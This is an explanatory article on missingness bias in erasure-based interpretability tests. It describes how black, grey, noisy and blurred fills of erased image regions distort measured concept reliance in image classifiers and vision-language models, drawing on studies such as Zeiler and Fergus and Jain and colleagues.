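# Missingness bias and the choice of fill when erasing image regions to test concept reliance

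## What does erasing part of an image test, and why must something fill the hole?

Missingness bias is a systematic change in a machine-learning model's output caused by how part of the input was removed, rather than by the loss of what that part contained. It mostly concerns computer-vision researchers, who test whether a model relies on a concept (a dog, a smile, a tumour) by erasing the part of an image that shows it and measuring how far the output falls. Something has to replace the erased pixels, and this fill can change the output by itself. Researchers also call the fill a baseline, a reference or an imputer.

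### Classifiers, units and activations

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a number, called the class score, for each of its categories. A last step called softmax usually turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The most widely used version of ImageNet, the standard training collection, has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training photographs.

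The model computes its scores from the photograph through layers of simpler computations, which produce many intermediate numbers. A unit is any one quantity that a researcher measures in these layers, whether a neuron, a channel, or a learned direction in the space of a layer's numbers. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. A unit whose activation is high for photographs of dogs and low for everything else could be responding to the dogs or, just as plausibly, to leashes or lawns. Concept reliance is how much an activation or a class score depends on a nameable thing, such as a dog, being in the picture.

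*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical convolutional network. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and slides 96 filters across it, each a 7-by-7 grid of learned weights. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The sums for one filter form a grid called a feature map. The network then sets negative sums to zero, and a step called pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Later layers do the same to the feature maps below them, so units in higher layers depend on larger areas of the image.

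A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side. It turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. Layers of attention then update every token by mixing in information from the others, using weights that the network computes from the tokens, so distant parts of the image can affect each other from the first layer on.

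Both designs learn from examples, which limits the inputs on which their outputs are meaningful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists the conditions under which models tend to generalise well: enough data, suitable built-in assumptions, and new inputs from the same distribution as the training set. An image unlike the training images is out of distribution. The network still returns a number for it, but training did little to determine what that number should be.

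### The before-and-after comparison

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use the example of a photograph of a dog held by its owner. Mask the owner, and the change in the prediction ought to show how much the model depends on a human being there. Mask the dog's snout, and the change ought to show how much the snout matters. The same procedure works on a single unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 8 on the intact photograph and 3 after a researcher erases the dog. Write *a* for the activation, *x* for the photograph and *x′* for the erased version:

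drop = *a*(*x*) − *a*(*x′*) = 8 − 3 = 5

The researcher reads the 5 as the unit's reliance on the dog.

A lot of interpretability research uses this subtraction. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 explanation methods that work by simulating the removal of features. They trace the logic to what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, and to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one and attributes any difference in outcome to that one. The inference is therefore valid only if the erased photograph differs from the original in just one respect.

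*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to concepts such as smiling in a classifier that labels faces male or female. A separate vision-language model, which matches images to text, scores each patch of the face for its resemblance to the concept. The method hides the patches that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the image's average, about 7 percent of all patches, and subtracts the new class probability from the old one. Averaging these differences over 50 images gives the concept's overall score. For each image, the method uses whichever of seven fills best removes the concept according to the vision-language model.

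Tokas and colleagues report that their method agrees with ground truth better than two older methods do. But their ground truth is itself an erasure test, in which they set the concept's pixels to zero. If the classifier reacts to the erased patches themselves rather than to the loss of the concept, the method and the ground truth could share the same error. They acknowledge that the two are similar and ran a further experiment to address this. The circularity is hard to avoid because nobody has an independent record of what a trained network relies on.

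### The grey square

The test in its familiar form goes back to a 2014 conference paper by Zeiler and Fergus, who wanted to know whether a classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on the surroundings. They covered one part of the image at a time with a grey square. For each position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation of one feature map in the fifth layer, the one that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. They then mapped how these values varied with the square's position.

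François Fleuret's course notes, *Visualizing the processing in the input*, describe a test that is easy to reproduce. Fleuret fills a 32-by-32 square with the mean pixel value, moves it two pixels at a time, and at each position compares the score for the predicted class (labrador, say) with the score on the intact image. A 224-by-224 image has 97 positions in each direction, so one heat map requires 9,409 runs of the network.

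Zeiler and Fergus showed results for three photographs, covering part of each with a square. In the first, a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face reduced both the strongest feature map's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In the second, the strongest feature map responded to the text on a car, but the class probability fell most when the square covered the wheel. In the third, an Afghan hound among people, the strongest feature map responded to the human faces, but the classification depended on the dog. A feature map and the network's output can therefore depend on different parts of the same photograph, so testing one does not show what the other depends on.

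Sliding the square across the image also partly checks whthe effect comes from the fill itself. The same grey patch covers every part of the image in turn, so if the activation collapses only when the patch covers the dog's face, greyness alone can't explain the collapse. The check is only partial because a grey square may disrupt a detailed region more than a blank wall.

In a second experiment, the same authors came closer to a proper comparison. They covered the left eye in five frontal photographs of dogs and measured how consistently the network's internal numbers changed from dog to dog, then repeated this for the right eye, the nose and random parts of the dog. Lower scores mean more consistent change. At the fifth layer, the scores were 0.069 for the left eye, 0.067 for the right eye, 0.079 for the nose and 0.107 for random parts, so covering an eye had a specific effect beyond that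 of covering any part. By the seventh layer, the gap had nearly closed, with 0.073 for random parts and 0.068 to 0.069 for the others. Five dogs is a very small sample, but the design is sound, and many later erasure tests don't use it.

Zeiler and Fergus did not argue for their choice of grey. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) credits Zhou and colleagues with using random pixel values instead in 2014.

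### Why there is no such thing as an empty pixel

A convolutional network takes an image as a full grid of numbers. Each filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds the results, so the erased region must still contain numbers. Setting them to zero still fills the region with a colour. In many systems that colour is black. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, which subtracts the average training image from every input, it is the average colour at each position.

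Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, make the same point with a medical example. A model that predicts risk from a patient's records has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, so someone who types in zero to hide the blood sugar reading has instead described a dying patient. Sturmfels and colleagues contrast this with cooperative game theory, the source of much of the mathematics behind attribution methods. Absence is well defined there because a player, unlike a pixel, can be left out of a coalition.

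Covert and colleagues put the difficulty formally. A trained model is a function *f* that needs all its inputs. The question "what would it output without the dog?" calls for a different object, a function *F*(*x*, *S*) that takes an image *x* and a set *S* of visible pixels and ignores everything outside *S*. The researcher has to build *F*, usually by plugging a fill *r* into the gaps:

*F*(*x*, *S*) = *f*(visible pixels of *x*, fill *r* elsewhere)

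Every choice of *r* gives an *F* that matches the model exactly on complete images, but the results can differ widely on incomplete ones. Training did not determine which choice is right, so the question about the dog has no single right answer, at least until someone defines "without".

People rarely notice this problem because they can tell when part of an image is covered. Someone who sees a photograph with a thumb over one corner knows that the thumb isn't part of the scene, and either ignores the corner or guesses what is behind it. A network's input doesn't mark the covered patch as missing. The network applies the same filters there as everywhere else, and the border of the patch is an edge like any other. Vision transformers are a partial exception, because a researcher can delete a patch's token and run attention on the rest.

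### What goes into a drop

Go back to the unit whose activation fell from 8 to 3. At least three things changed when the researcher blacked out the dog. The dog disappeared. So did everything else in the region, such as the collar, the fingers around the dog's chest and the bit of lawn between its legs. And a black shape appeared that no camera recorded. Roughly, then:

drop ≈ loss of the concept + loss of other content in the region + response to the fill

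We can observe only the total drop in activation. A drop of 5 might be 4 for the dog, ½ for the collar and ½ for the black shape, or it might be 1, 1 and 3. The fill term can also be negative. If losing the dog lowers the activation by 7 and the black shape raises it by 2, the drop is again 5, and the test understates the unit's reliance on the dog.

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, give a two-part version of this for a classifier's accuracy. They divide the accuracy lost after erasure into a part due to lost information and a part due to artifacts of the erasure, and note that in general only the sum is measurable. Their information term covers the concept and its neighbours together. This suits their purpose because they are grading attribution methods (procedures that score pixels by importance), for which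 it doesn't matter what the pixels depict. To put an upper bound on the artifact term, they erase the least important pixels first, which removes little information, and then correct for differences in the shape of the erased areas. With blur as the fill, on a standard convolutional network, the bound was low enough for them to rank four attribution methods.

The ceiling depends on assuming that losing information never improves accuracy. That is reasonable for accuracy averaged over thousands of images, but much less so for a single unit's activation, since erasing the owner might well raise the activation if human faces suppress it.

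The fill term is easy to overlook because many methods assume it is zero. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) points out that these methods often treat erasure as neutral, and gives a counterexample in which a fine-tuned vision transformer correctly labels a brain scan "tumor". Blacking out patches unrelated to the tumour flips the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. The erased patches held no relevant content, so almost all of the change comes from the fill.

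The formula uses "≈" because networks are not additive. Suppose a unit adds 3 for fur and 2 for a collar, subtracts 4, and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. With both in view, its activation is 1. Erasing either one, or both, lowers it to 0, so the separate drops add up to 2 while the joint drop is only 1. Pooling can produce the opposite. If a unit keeps the larger of two signals, 3 from the dog's face and 3 from its paws, then erasing either one changes nothing and erasing both lowers the activation by 3. A researcher who erased only the face would conclude that the unit doesn't rely on dogs. So even with a perfectly neutral fill, the way a drop is divided among the erased parts would be partly arbitrary.

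### Erased pixels and a scene without the dog

Erasing the dog also doesn't quite test what people usually want to know, which is how the unit would respond to a photograph of the same owner with no dog there in the first place. In that photograph, the owner's arms would hang at their sides, the lawn would continue behind them, and there would be no dog-shaped patch. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, say that a deletion should ideally simulate a plausible imaging effect of this kind. They have no access to the process that generates images, so they use three substitutes: a constant colour, noise, and blur.

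Covert and colleagues favour averaging the model's output over everything that could plausibly fill the hole, weighted by how likely each fill is given the rest of the picture. They show that this is the only kind of removal consistent with both the data distribution and the ordinary rules of probability. But it tests how the model responds when the hole's contents are unknown, not when the dog is known to be absent. The owner is still cradling something on a lawn, with a leash round one wrist, so most plausible fills contain a dog. Say 9 in 10 do, and the unit's activation is 8 with a dog and 1 without. The average is then 7.3, a drop of only 0.7, even though the unit depends heavily on dogs.

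*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) set an early standard for the ordinary test, which overwrites pixels. Under that standard, an ideal method removes the information without introducing spurious structure, greatly disrupting the image's statistics, or moving the image far from the kind of data the model was trained on. These requirements conflict. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) checked whether common fills removed information and stayed close to the training distribution, and found none that did both.

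## How can the fill change the output by itself?

Picard and colleagues tested whether a fill acts as content by giving image classifiers pictures made entirely of fill. If a fill carried no information for the classifiers, every class would get nearly the same score, but for most of the fills they tried, the classifiers confidently predicted a class. They conclude that what counts as empty depends on the model and its training data.

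An erasure test rarely covers the whole image, though, and a black patch might not disrupt a network's output when a dog is still visible beside it. Jain and colleagues, who named missingness bias, provide the most detailed evidence on partly erased photographs.

### Blacking out patches of ImageNet photographs

Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet and tested it on 10,000 validation images. They divided each 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, blacked out more and more of the patches, and recorded how the network's top label changed.

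They repeated this with patches erased in random order, most salient first, and least salient first. A patch's salience was its average value in a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the output. Erasing the least salient patches first is the most useful order for detecting bias because it mostly removes background. If only lost content mattered, the label should stay the same for a while.

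Erasing random patches from one photograph of a flatworm changed ResNet-50's label to "crossword puzzle", and erasing patches in order of salience changed it to "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". Across the 10,000 images, the share of labels that flipped rose quickly in all three erasure orders, including the one that spared the salient patches.

The new labels were also concentrated in a few classes. Jain and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is high when labels spread evenly over the classes and low when they bunch together. If *p*(*c*) is the share of images that receive label *c*, then

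entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*)

On intact images, ResNet-50 assigned labels roughly evenly across classes. The entropy of its labels fell sharply as the black area grew. For scale, labels spread evenly over 1,000 classes have an entropy of 9.97 bits, and over 30 classes, 4.9 bits. With half of each image blacked out at random, its predictions skewed towards a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

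A changed label can still be reasonable. If the black patches hide a terrier's markings, another breed of terrier is a sensible guess. So when a label changed, Jain and colleagues also measured how close the new one was to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones.

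Lost content could explain some of these results. Salience is only a rough guide to what a network uses, and a network that relies on the background should change its answer when the background is removed. Lost content could also explain the fall in entropy, because a network with no useful information left must still output some label and may choose the same few every time. But it is hard to explain the loss of relevance this way, because three-quarters of the photograph was still visible. When the same researchers gave a vision transformer only the visible patches, its new labels stayed related to the old ones, so those patches held enough information for a reasonable guess.

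Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller ResNet, in two older convolutional designs (VGG-16 and Inception-v3), and in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. It also appeared when they erased irregular regions that followed the contours of the image, and when they used other fills.

Another of their experiments is closer to a concept test. MS-COCO is a collection of photographs in which annotators have drawn a box around each object from 80 categories. Jain and colleagues trained networks to list the objects in a photograph, then took the 21,634 validation images that contain people. They erased the area inside each "person" box, except where it overlapped another object's box, and compared the lists of other objects before and after. Those objects all stayed in view, but blacking out the people still changed ResNet-50's list, and changed it more than deleting the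 same areas changed the transformer's. Some of that change may not be bias, since a person with a raised arm is some evidence of a tennis racket. But treating the whole change as reliance on people would overestimate that reliance.

### Why the network predicts crosswords

Jain and colleagues remark that "crossword puzzle" is not an altogether unreasonable label for a randomly masked photograph. The borders between black and visible patches are straight horizontal or vertical lines, usually with strong contrast, that fall on a regular 16-pixel grid. Early filters in a convolutional network respond to such edges, and later layers combine them into corners, grids and textures. ImageNet includes photographs of crosswords, jigsaw puzzles and mazes, so the network has learned to associate such patterns with those labels. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over the whole image before it computes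 the class scores, so grid-like evidence from every part of the picture counts towards "crossword puzzle", while the flatworm occupies only part of it.

Ordinary training includes no masked photographs, but it does teach a network what crosswords look like, and the mask looks like one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) is therefore slightly misleading, for a network trained this way, when it describes the model as learning to associate the masking pattern itself with certain predictions.

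If edges are part of the cause, larger patches should cause less bias, because they create less edge for the same black area. Erasing a random half of an image in 16-pixel patches creates about 2,900 pixels of border between black and visible areas, compared with about 700 for 56-pixel patches. Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large patches. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because large patches also leave larger unbroken pieces of the photograph.

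*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) provides more direct evidence that the pattern of erasure matters. Wang and Wang masked single pixels of ImageNet photographs, filling them with zeros or random noise, and tracked VGG-16's score for the correct class. One masking order came from Grad-CAM, an attribution method whose highest-ranked pixels form connected areas. At first, masking random pixels lowered the score faster than masking the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest. Taken at face value, this would mean that random pixels matter more to the network than Grad-CAM's highest-ranked ones.

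To separate the effect of location from that of pattern, Wang and Wang masked a random subset of the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, so the erased pixels were scattered across much the same area as before. This lowered the score faster than masking in Grad-CAM's own order or fully at random. Scattered gaps probably hide less from a person than one solid gap of the same size, because the neighbouring pixels show roughly what is missing. The network did worse with scattered gaps, which suggests that much of the damage came from the speckled pattern itself. Wang and Wang note that the separation is only approximate, because nobody can change the scatter without also changing the location or number of masked pixels.

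For the erased dog, this means that the fill term in the drop can depend on the hole's size, outline and number of separate pieces, as well as on the fill's colour.

### What the bias does to explanations

Many attribution methods work by erasing things, so a biased response to erasure ends up in their results. Jain and colleagues examined one of the best known, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). For a single photograph, their version of LIME works as follows:

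1. Make 1,000 copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of patches erased.
2. Run the network on every copy and record the score of the class it predicted for the intact photograph.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts this score from which patches are visible.
4. Treat each patch's weight in the formula as its importance.

If each patch has an even chance of being erased, half of a typical copy is fill. ResNet-50 predicts mazes and cartons under roughly this condition, so LIME fits its formula to scores that partly reflect the black squares.

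If the fill were neutral, its colour wouldn't matter. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to either zero or the maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the patches LIME ranked highest using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists of 20 from 196 patches share about two, so they score about 2/38, or 0.05. Averaged over 10,000 images and all pairs, ResNet-50's explanations agreed only slightly better than random lists.

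So a researcher who used a red fill and one who used a blue fill would have named largely different patches as important for the same network and photograph. Some of the disagreement may come from LIME's own sampling, because 1,000 copies is few for estimating 196 weights. Saturated red and cyan are also harsh fills, but the eight fills included black and white, which are both common in practice.

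Jain and colleagues then checked whether the explanations described the network at all. The usual check is to erase the patches that an explanation ranks highest and see how soon the label flips. A better explanation should flip it sooner. They compared four sets of rankings for ResNet-50:

- LIME's ranking for the network itself
- LIME's ranking for a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start
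- LIME's ranking for a vision transformer
- a random ranking

All four flipped the labels at about the same rate. The result was similar for Fong and Vedaldi's method, which searches for a small mask that lowers the class score.

LIME's rankings might have been no better than chance, or they might have been informative while the check was too insensitive to show it, because black patches flip the label wherever they land. Jain and colleagues favor the second explanation and argue that the bias the check introduces affected the predictions more than the importance of the erased patches did. When they retrained ResNet-50 on partly erased images, the same check showed differences between the rankings, and the network's own ranking scored best. Under either explanation, a flipped label after erasing the dog is weak evidence that a network like the original ResNet-50 relies on the dog, because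 erasing the same number of random patches might have flipped it too.

### Measuring the shift in class frequencies

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias with a single number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another. They run the model on intact images and on copies in which each patch has a fixed chance of being erased, and they count only the top label for each image. Let *p*(*c*) be the share of intact images that the model assigns to class *c*, and *q*(*c*) the share of erased images. Then

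missingness bias = Σ *q*(*c*) ln( *q*(*c*) / *p*(*c*) )

where the sum runs over all the classes. The ratio *q*(*c*)/*p*(*c*) is above 1 for a class that becomes more common after erasure and below 1 for a class that becomes rarer. The logarithm makes these contributions positive and negative respectively, and the factor *q*(*c*) weights each one by how common the class is after erasure. The total is zero if the frequencies don't change and positive otherwise.

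Take 100 invented brain scans. A model labels 50 of the intact scans "tumor" and 50 "healthy". After erasure, it labels 20 "tumor" and 80 "healthy". The bias is then

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

This measure nearly equals the entropy that ResNet-50's labels lose after erasure. ImageNet's validation set has the same number of images in every class, so a good classifier's labels on intact images are spread almost evenly. When *p* is exactly even, the KL divergence equals the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy after erasure, provided that both use the same logarithm base.

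The measure compares totals, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model labels 50 images "tumor" and 50 "healthy", and erasure flips 25 of each. The totals stay the same, so the measured bias is zero, although half of the labels have changed. A fall in confidence from 99 to 51 percent doesn't affect the measure either, because the top label stays the same.

The calculation can also count a correct response as bias. If the erased patches had completely covered the tumours in 30 of the 100 scans, a radiologist shown the same images might also find fewer tumours. It would give 0.193 again, even though the radiologist could not have seen the covered tumours.

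Sridhar and colleagues' own brain-scan results are harder to dismiss in this way. The vision transformer in the earlier example switched to "healthy" with the tumour still visible. The same model still predicted "tumor" when given only a subset of the relevant features, so erasure doesn't always flip the label. The skew towards "healthy" also appeared across the dataset, which makes the example less likely to be a fluke. The skew persisted when they avoided erasing the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

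Sridhar and colleagues don't explain why the skew runs towards "healthy". One possibility is that the model learned to treat black areas as places where nothing is wrong, since they mention that some of the scans already contain black patches. If so, a fill can mislead a model by looking familiar as well as by looking like something else, as black squares on a flatworm do. The example also shows that filling regions with black pixels can affect transformers too. Deleting the patches' tokens is a different operation, and so is the remedy Sridhar and colleagues propose, which adjusts the model's output scores afterwards.

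### Newer models

Jain and colleagues tested networks that were in common use in 2022, and the only alterations they made to the training images were random crops and mirroring. They did not use CutMix, a popular technique that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. A network trained with CutMix has seen many abrupt rectangular borders, so it might respond less strongly to a black square.

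Newer encoders, the networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, show some sign of greater robustness. *OASIC* (2026), a paper on recognising partly hidden objects, examined DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. When grey patches covered part of the image, DINOv2's attention maps stayed fairly stable and concentrated on the visible parts of the object. Stable attention maps are weaker evidence of robustness than a count of changed labels, though.

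The more precise recent measurements come from multimodal models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. These models can also run without an image, so researchers can compare a fill directly with real absence. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, using Qwen3-VL-4B and 100 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. They replaced the whole image with a fill and used KL divergence to compare the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with those it gave from the text alone. A perfect stand-in for absence would score zero. Black scored 2.72, blur 3.14 and grey 3.27, while blocking the model's attention to the image tokens scored 0.37.

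These differences are large. If the text alone led to an even split between "yes" and "no", a divergence of 2.72 would mean that the fill had pushed the model to about 99.9 percent certainty in one answer. A likely reason is that a black picture contains no dog, so "no" is the correct answer when the model is asked whether there is one, whereas a model with no picture can only guess. The score for blur may partly reflect the original content that a blurred image keeps.

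Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also found that some conclusions hold across different fills. Their method uses erasure to score how far each answer depends on the wording of the question rather than on the image. They ranked the 100 questions by this score under each fill and compared the rankings with the one from blocked attention. The rank correlations were between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. But the average score for questions the model got wrong changed sign, from 0.18 with blocked attention to −0.15 with a black fill. For this model, the order of the questions was much more reliable than the size of any one score.

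Blank images can also produce definite actions. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) had the model Gemma 4 steer a simulated rover by choosing one of five commands every second. It chose "stop" on 81.6 percent of steps with real camera images and on all 5,000 steps with blank ones. Stopping may well be sensible for a rover that can't see, but it is a response to the blank image, so the change can't be attributed entirely to the loss of what the camera had been showing.

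The effect of a blank's colour depends on what the researcher measures. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers a question about an image when it receives a blank instead. The model answered 72.6 percent of the time with black, 73.2 with white, 73.6 with noise and 74.6 with grey, differences small enough to be chance. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) describes a small program that learns to predict whether a multimodal model's answer is right, partly by comparing the model's internal numbers for the real image and for a blank. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the program's accuracy fell by 12.3 points when white replaced black as the blank, and by 9.7 points when random noise did. The paper attributes the loss with white to meaningfully different internal states.

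The two papers don't contradict each other, because they tested different things. Together they suggest that fills can seem interchangeable in a model's overall behaviour but affect its internal numbers differently. A test of a single unit measures one of those numbers, so an unchanged final answer doesn't show that the fill is harmless.

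## What do black, grey, blurred and noisy fills leave behind?

Most erasure tests build the erased photograph *x′* in the same way, which Tokas and colleagues write as

*x′* = *M* · fill(*x*) + (1 − *M*) · *x*

The mask *M* equals 1 inside the erased region and 0 outside it. The software makes a filled version of the whole photograph, then copies the erased region from that version into the original. Pixels outside the region are the same under every fill, so two fills can give different drops only because of what they put inside the region and the border this makes with the rest of the photograph.

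### Black, grey and other single colours

A black fill sets the red, green and blue values of every erased pixel to zero. It removes the region's colour, texture and shading, and leaves only its outline and position. It also adds a flat dark shape, which stands out against snow and nearly vanishes in a night scene, while a white fill does the reverse. Tokas and colleagues offer both so that dark and pale concepts can each get a contrasting fill.

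"Zero fill" can mean black or grey, depending on whether a programmer writes the zeros before or after normalising the image. Most classifiers first normalise an image by subtracting each colour channel's average over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. *Mask What Matters* (2026), a paper on multimodal models that report objects that aren't there, gives the value of black after this step as −mean/SD for each channel. With the usual ImageNet constants, that is about −2.1 for red, −2.0 for green and −1.8 for blue. Zeros written after normalisation instead produce ImageNet's average colour, a brownish grey with the values 124, 116 and 104 on a scale from 0 to 255.

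The grey fill is the dataset mean, so every normalised pixel in it is zero, and a first-layer filter in the middle of the patch outputs only its constant term. At the edge, the filter covers both photograph and grey and responds to the step between them. Grey removes as much as black does but usually makes a weaker border, because most pixels are closer to the average colour than to black.

Some researchers use the photograph's average colour instead, which leaks a little of the original. For example, an erased dog on a meadow becomes a greenish patch. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) tests a related fill, a single colour picked at random from those in the photograph. A random colour chosen without looking at the photograph leaks nothing, but it may clash with its surroundings.

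Softening the border is another option. *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) uses masks that fade gradually, so a region is fully grey only near its centre. This removes the hard edge but leaves part of the dog faintly visible around the rim. All the masks compared in the paper had soft edges, so the results don't measure how much harm a hard edge does.

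### Why the colour matters even for the simplest unit

One might hope that single colours differ only in the edges they create. But the colour matters even for a unit that can't detect edges at all. Take a linear unit, which multiplies each pixel *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results:

*a*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + constant

Replacing pixel *i* with the fill value *b*ᵢ changes only one term of the sum, from *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ to *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. The drop is therefore

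dropᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

Suppose the unit has two pixels with weights 3 and 1, and their values are 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Erasing one pixel at a time gives these drops:

| Fill value | Drop from erasing pixel 1 | Drop from erasing pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |
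| 1 (white) | 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5 | 1 × (−0.1) = −0.1 |

With a black fill, pixel 1 looks more important than the other pixel. The order reverses at a fill of 0.3. A mid-grey fill matches pixel 1's original value of 0.5, so pixel 1 appears not to matter at all, although its weight is three times as large. With white, both drops are negative, as if the unit responded to the absence of whatever the pixels showed.

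Each of these numbers correctly gives the change in activation when a pixel goes from *x*ᵢ to *b*ᵢ, but it is a mistake to read that change as the pixel's importance in general. For a linear unit, a researcher could recover the weight by dividing each drop by *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ, unless *x*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ. No such correction exists for a deep network, because the effect of a pixel depends on all the others.

The same term is also a problem for integrated gradients, an attribution method, as Sturmfels and colleagues explain in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. The method moves in small steps from a baseline image to the real one, averages the slope of the output with respect to each pixel over those steps, and multiplies the result by the pixel's difference from the baseline. For a linear unit the slope is always *w*ᵢ, so the score is *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ). A pixel that matches the baseline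 scores zero however the network uses it, so with a black baseline, integrated gradients can't highlight the black parts of a killer whale.

In any network, linear or not, erasure can't detect reliance on a region that already matches the fill. If a dog's nose is pure black, painting it black leaves the image unchanged, so no unit's activation can fall. Sturmfels and colleagues try a "maximum distance" baseline, which guarantees a change everywhere by moving each pixel as far as the valid range allows. But pixels darker than mid-grey turn white and lighter ones turn black, which produces a stark negative of the photograph. As they point out, this image still contains a lot of information about the original.

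### Noise

Per-pixel noise gives each erased pixel its own random value. Because these values don't depend on the photograph, noise removes the content as thoroughly as a single colour does. It also avoids a perfectly flat surface, which real photographs almost never contain, but it adds texture.

A filter that detects edges typically has weights that sum to zero, so on a flat patch of any colour it outputs only its constant term. On noise with standard deviation *s*, its outputs scatter around zero with a standard deviation of *s*‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The network then sets the negative outputs to zero, which leaves an average of about 0.4*s*‖*w*‖. With weights of 1 and −1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.2, that average is 0.11, compared with 0 on plain grey.

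Averaging the results over many draws of noise doesn't remove this effect. It would for a linear unit, because the average drop depends only on the average fill, so noise spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives the same average drops as mid-grey. But once a network discards negative values, noise produces activity that a uniform fill of its average colour would not.

Noise fills also differ a lot from one another. Tokas and colleagues draw each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 20, on the scale from 0 to 255, and clip it to the valid range. If implemented as described, this sets half of the values to zero and gives an average of about 8, so the patch is nearly black with faint speckles. Another of their fills blurs this noise into an almost uniform patch of the same dark shade. Three of their seven fills are therefore close to black, so the set is less varied than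 the names suggest.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, match the noise to the photograph in order to limit the shift away from normal images:

fill = (standard bell-curve noise) × SD(*x*) + mean(*x*)

The patch then has roughly the photograph's overall brightness and contrast. It still doesn't look like part of a photograph, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, while the patch's pixels are independent. Formby and colleagues trained their classifier on noise-masked images as well as whole ones, so its good accuracy on masked images doesn't show how an ordinary classifier would react.

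Other researchers add noise to the pixels instead of replacing them. Picard and colleagues analyse this case for a linear model. If *b*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ξ*, where *ξ* is a random number between 0 and 1, the drop is −*w*ᵢ*ξ*, which averages −*w*ᵢ/2 and doesn't depend on the pixel's own value. In the example above, the average drops would be −1.5 and −0.5 whatever the two pixels showed, so the test would measure only the unit's sensitivity to brightening.

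### Blur

A blur fill replaces each erased pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This removes fine detail such as fur, eyes and whiskers, but leaves broad areas of colour and shading. It adds less new visual content than the other fills because the blurred patch roughly matches the colour of its surroundings. The software usually blurs the whole photograph before copying the patch in, so some colour from outside the erased region also bleeds into the patch.

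Blurs vary widely in strength. Tokas and colleagues use a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. Jain and colleagues use a standard deviation of 10 pixels but cut the curve off 10 pixels from the centre, which makes it close to a plain average over a 21-by-21 square. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a brown dog that fills half the frame would remain a brown, roughly dog-shaped blob.

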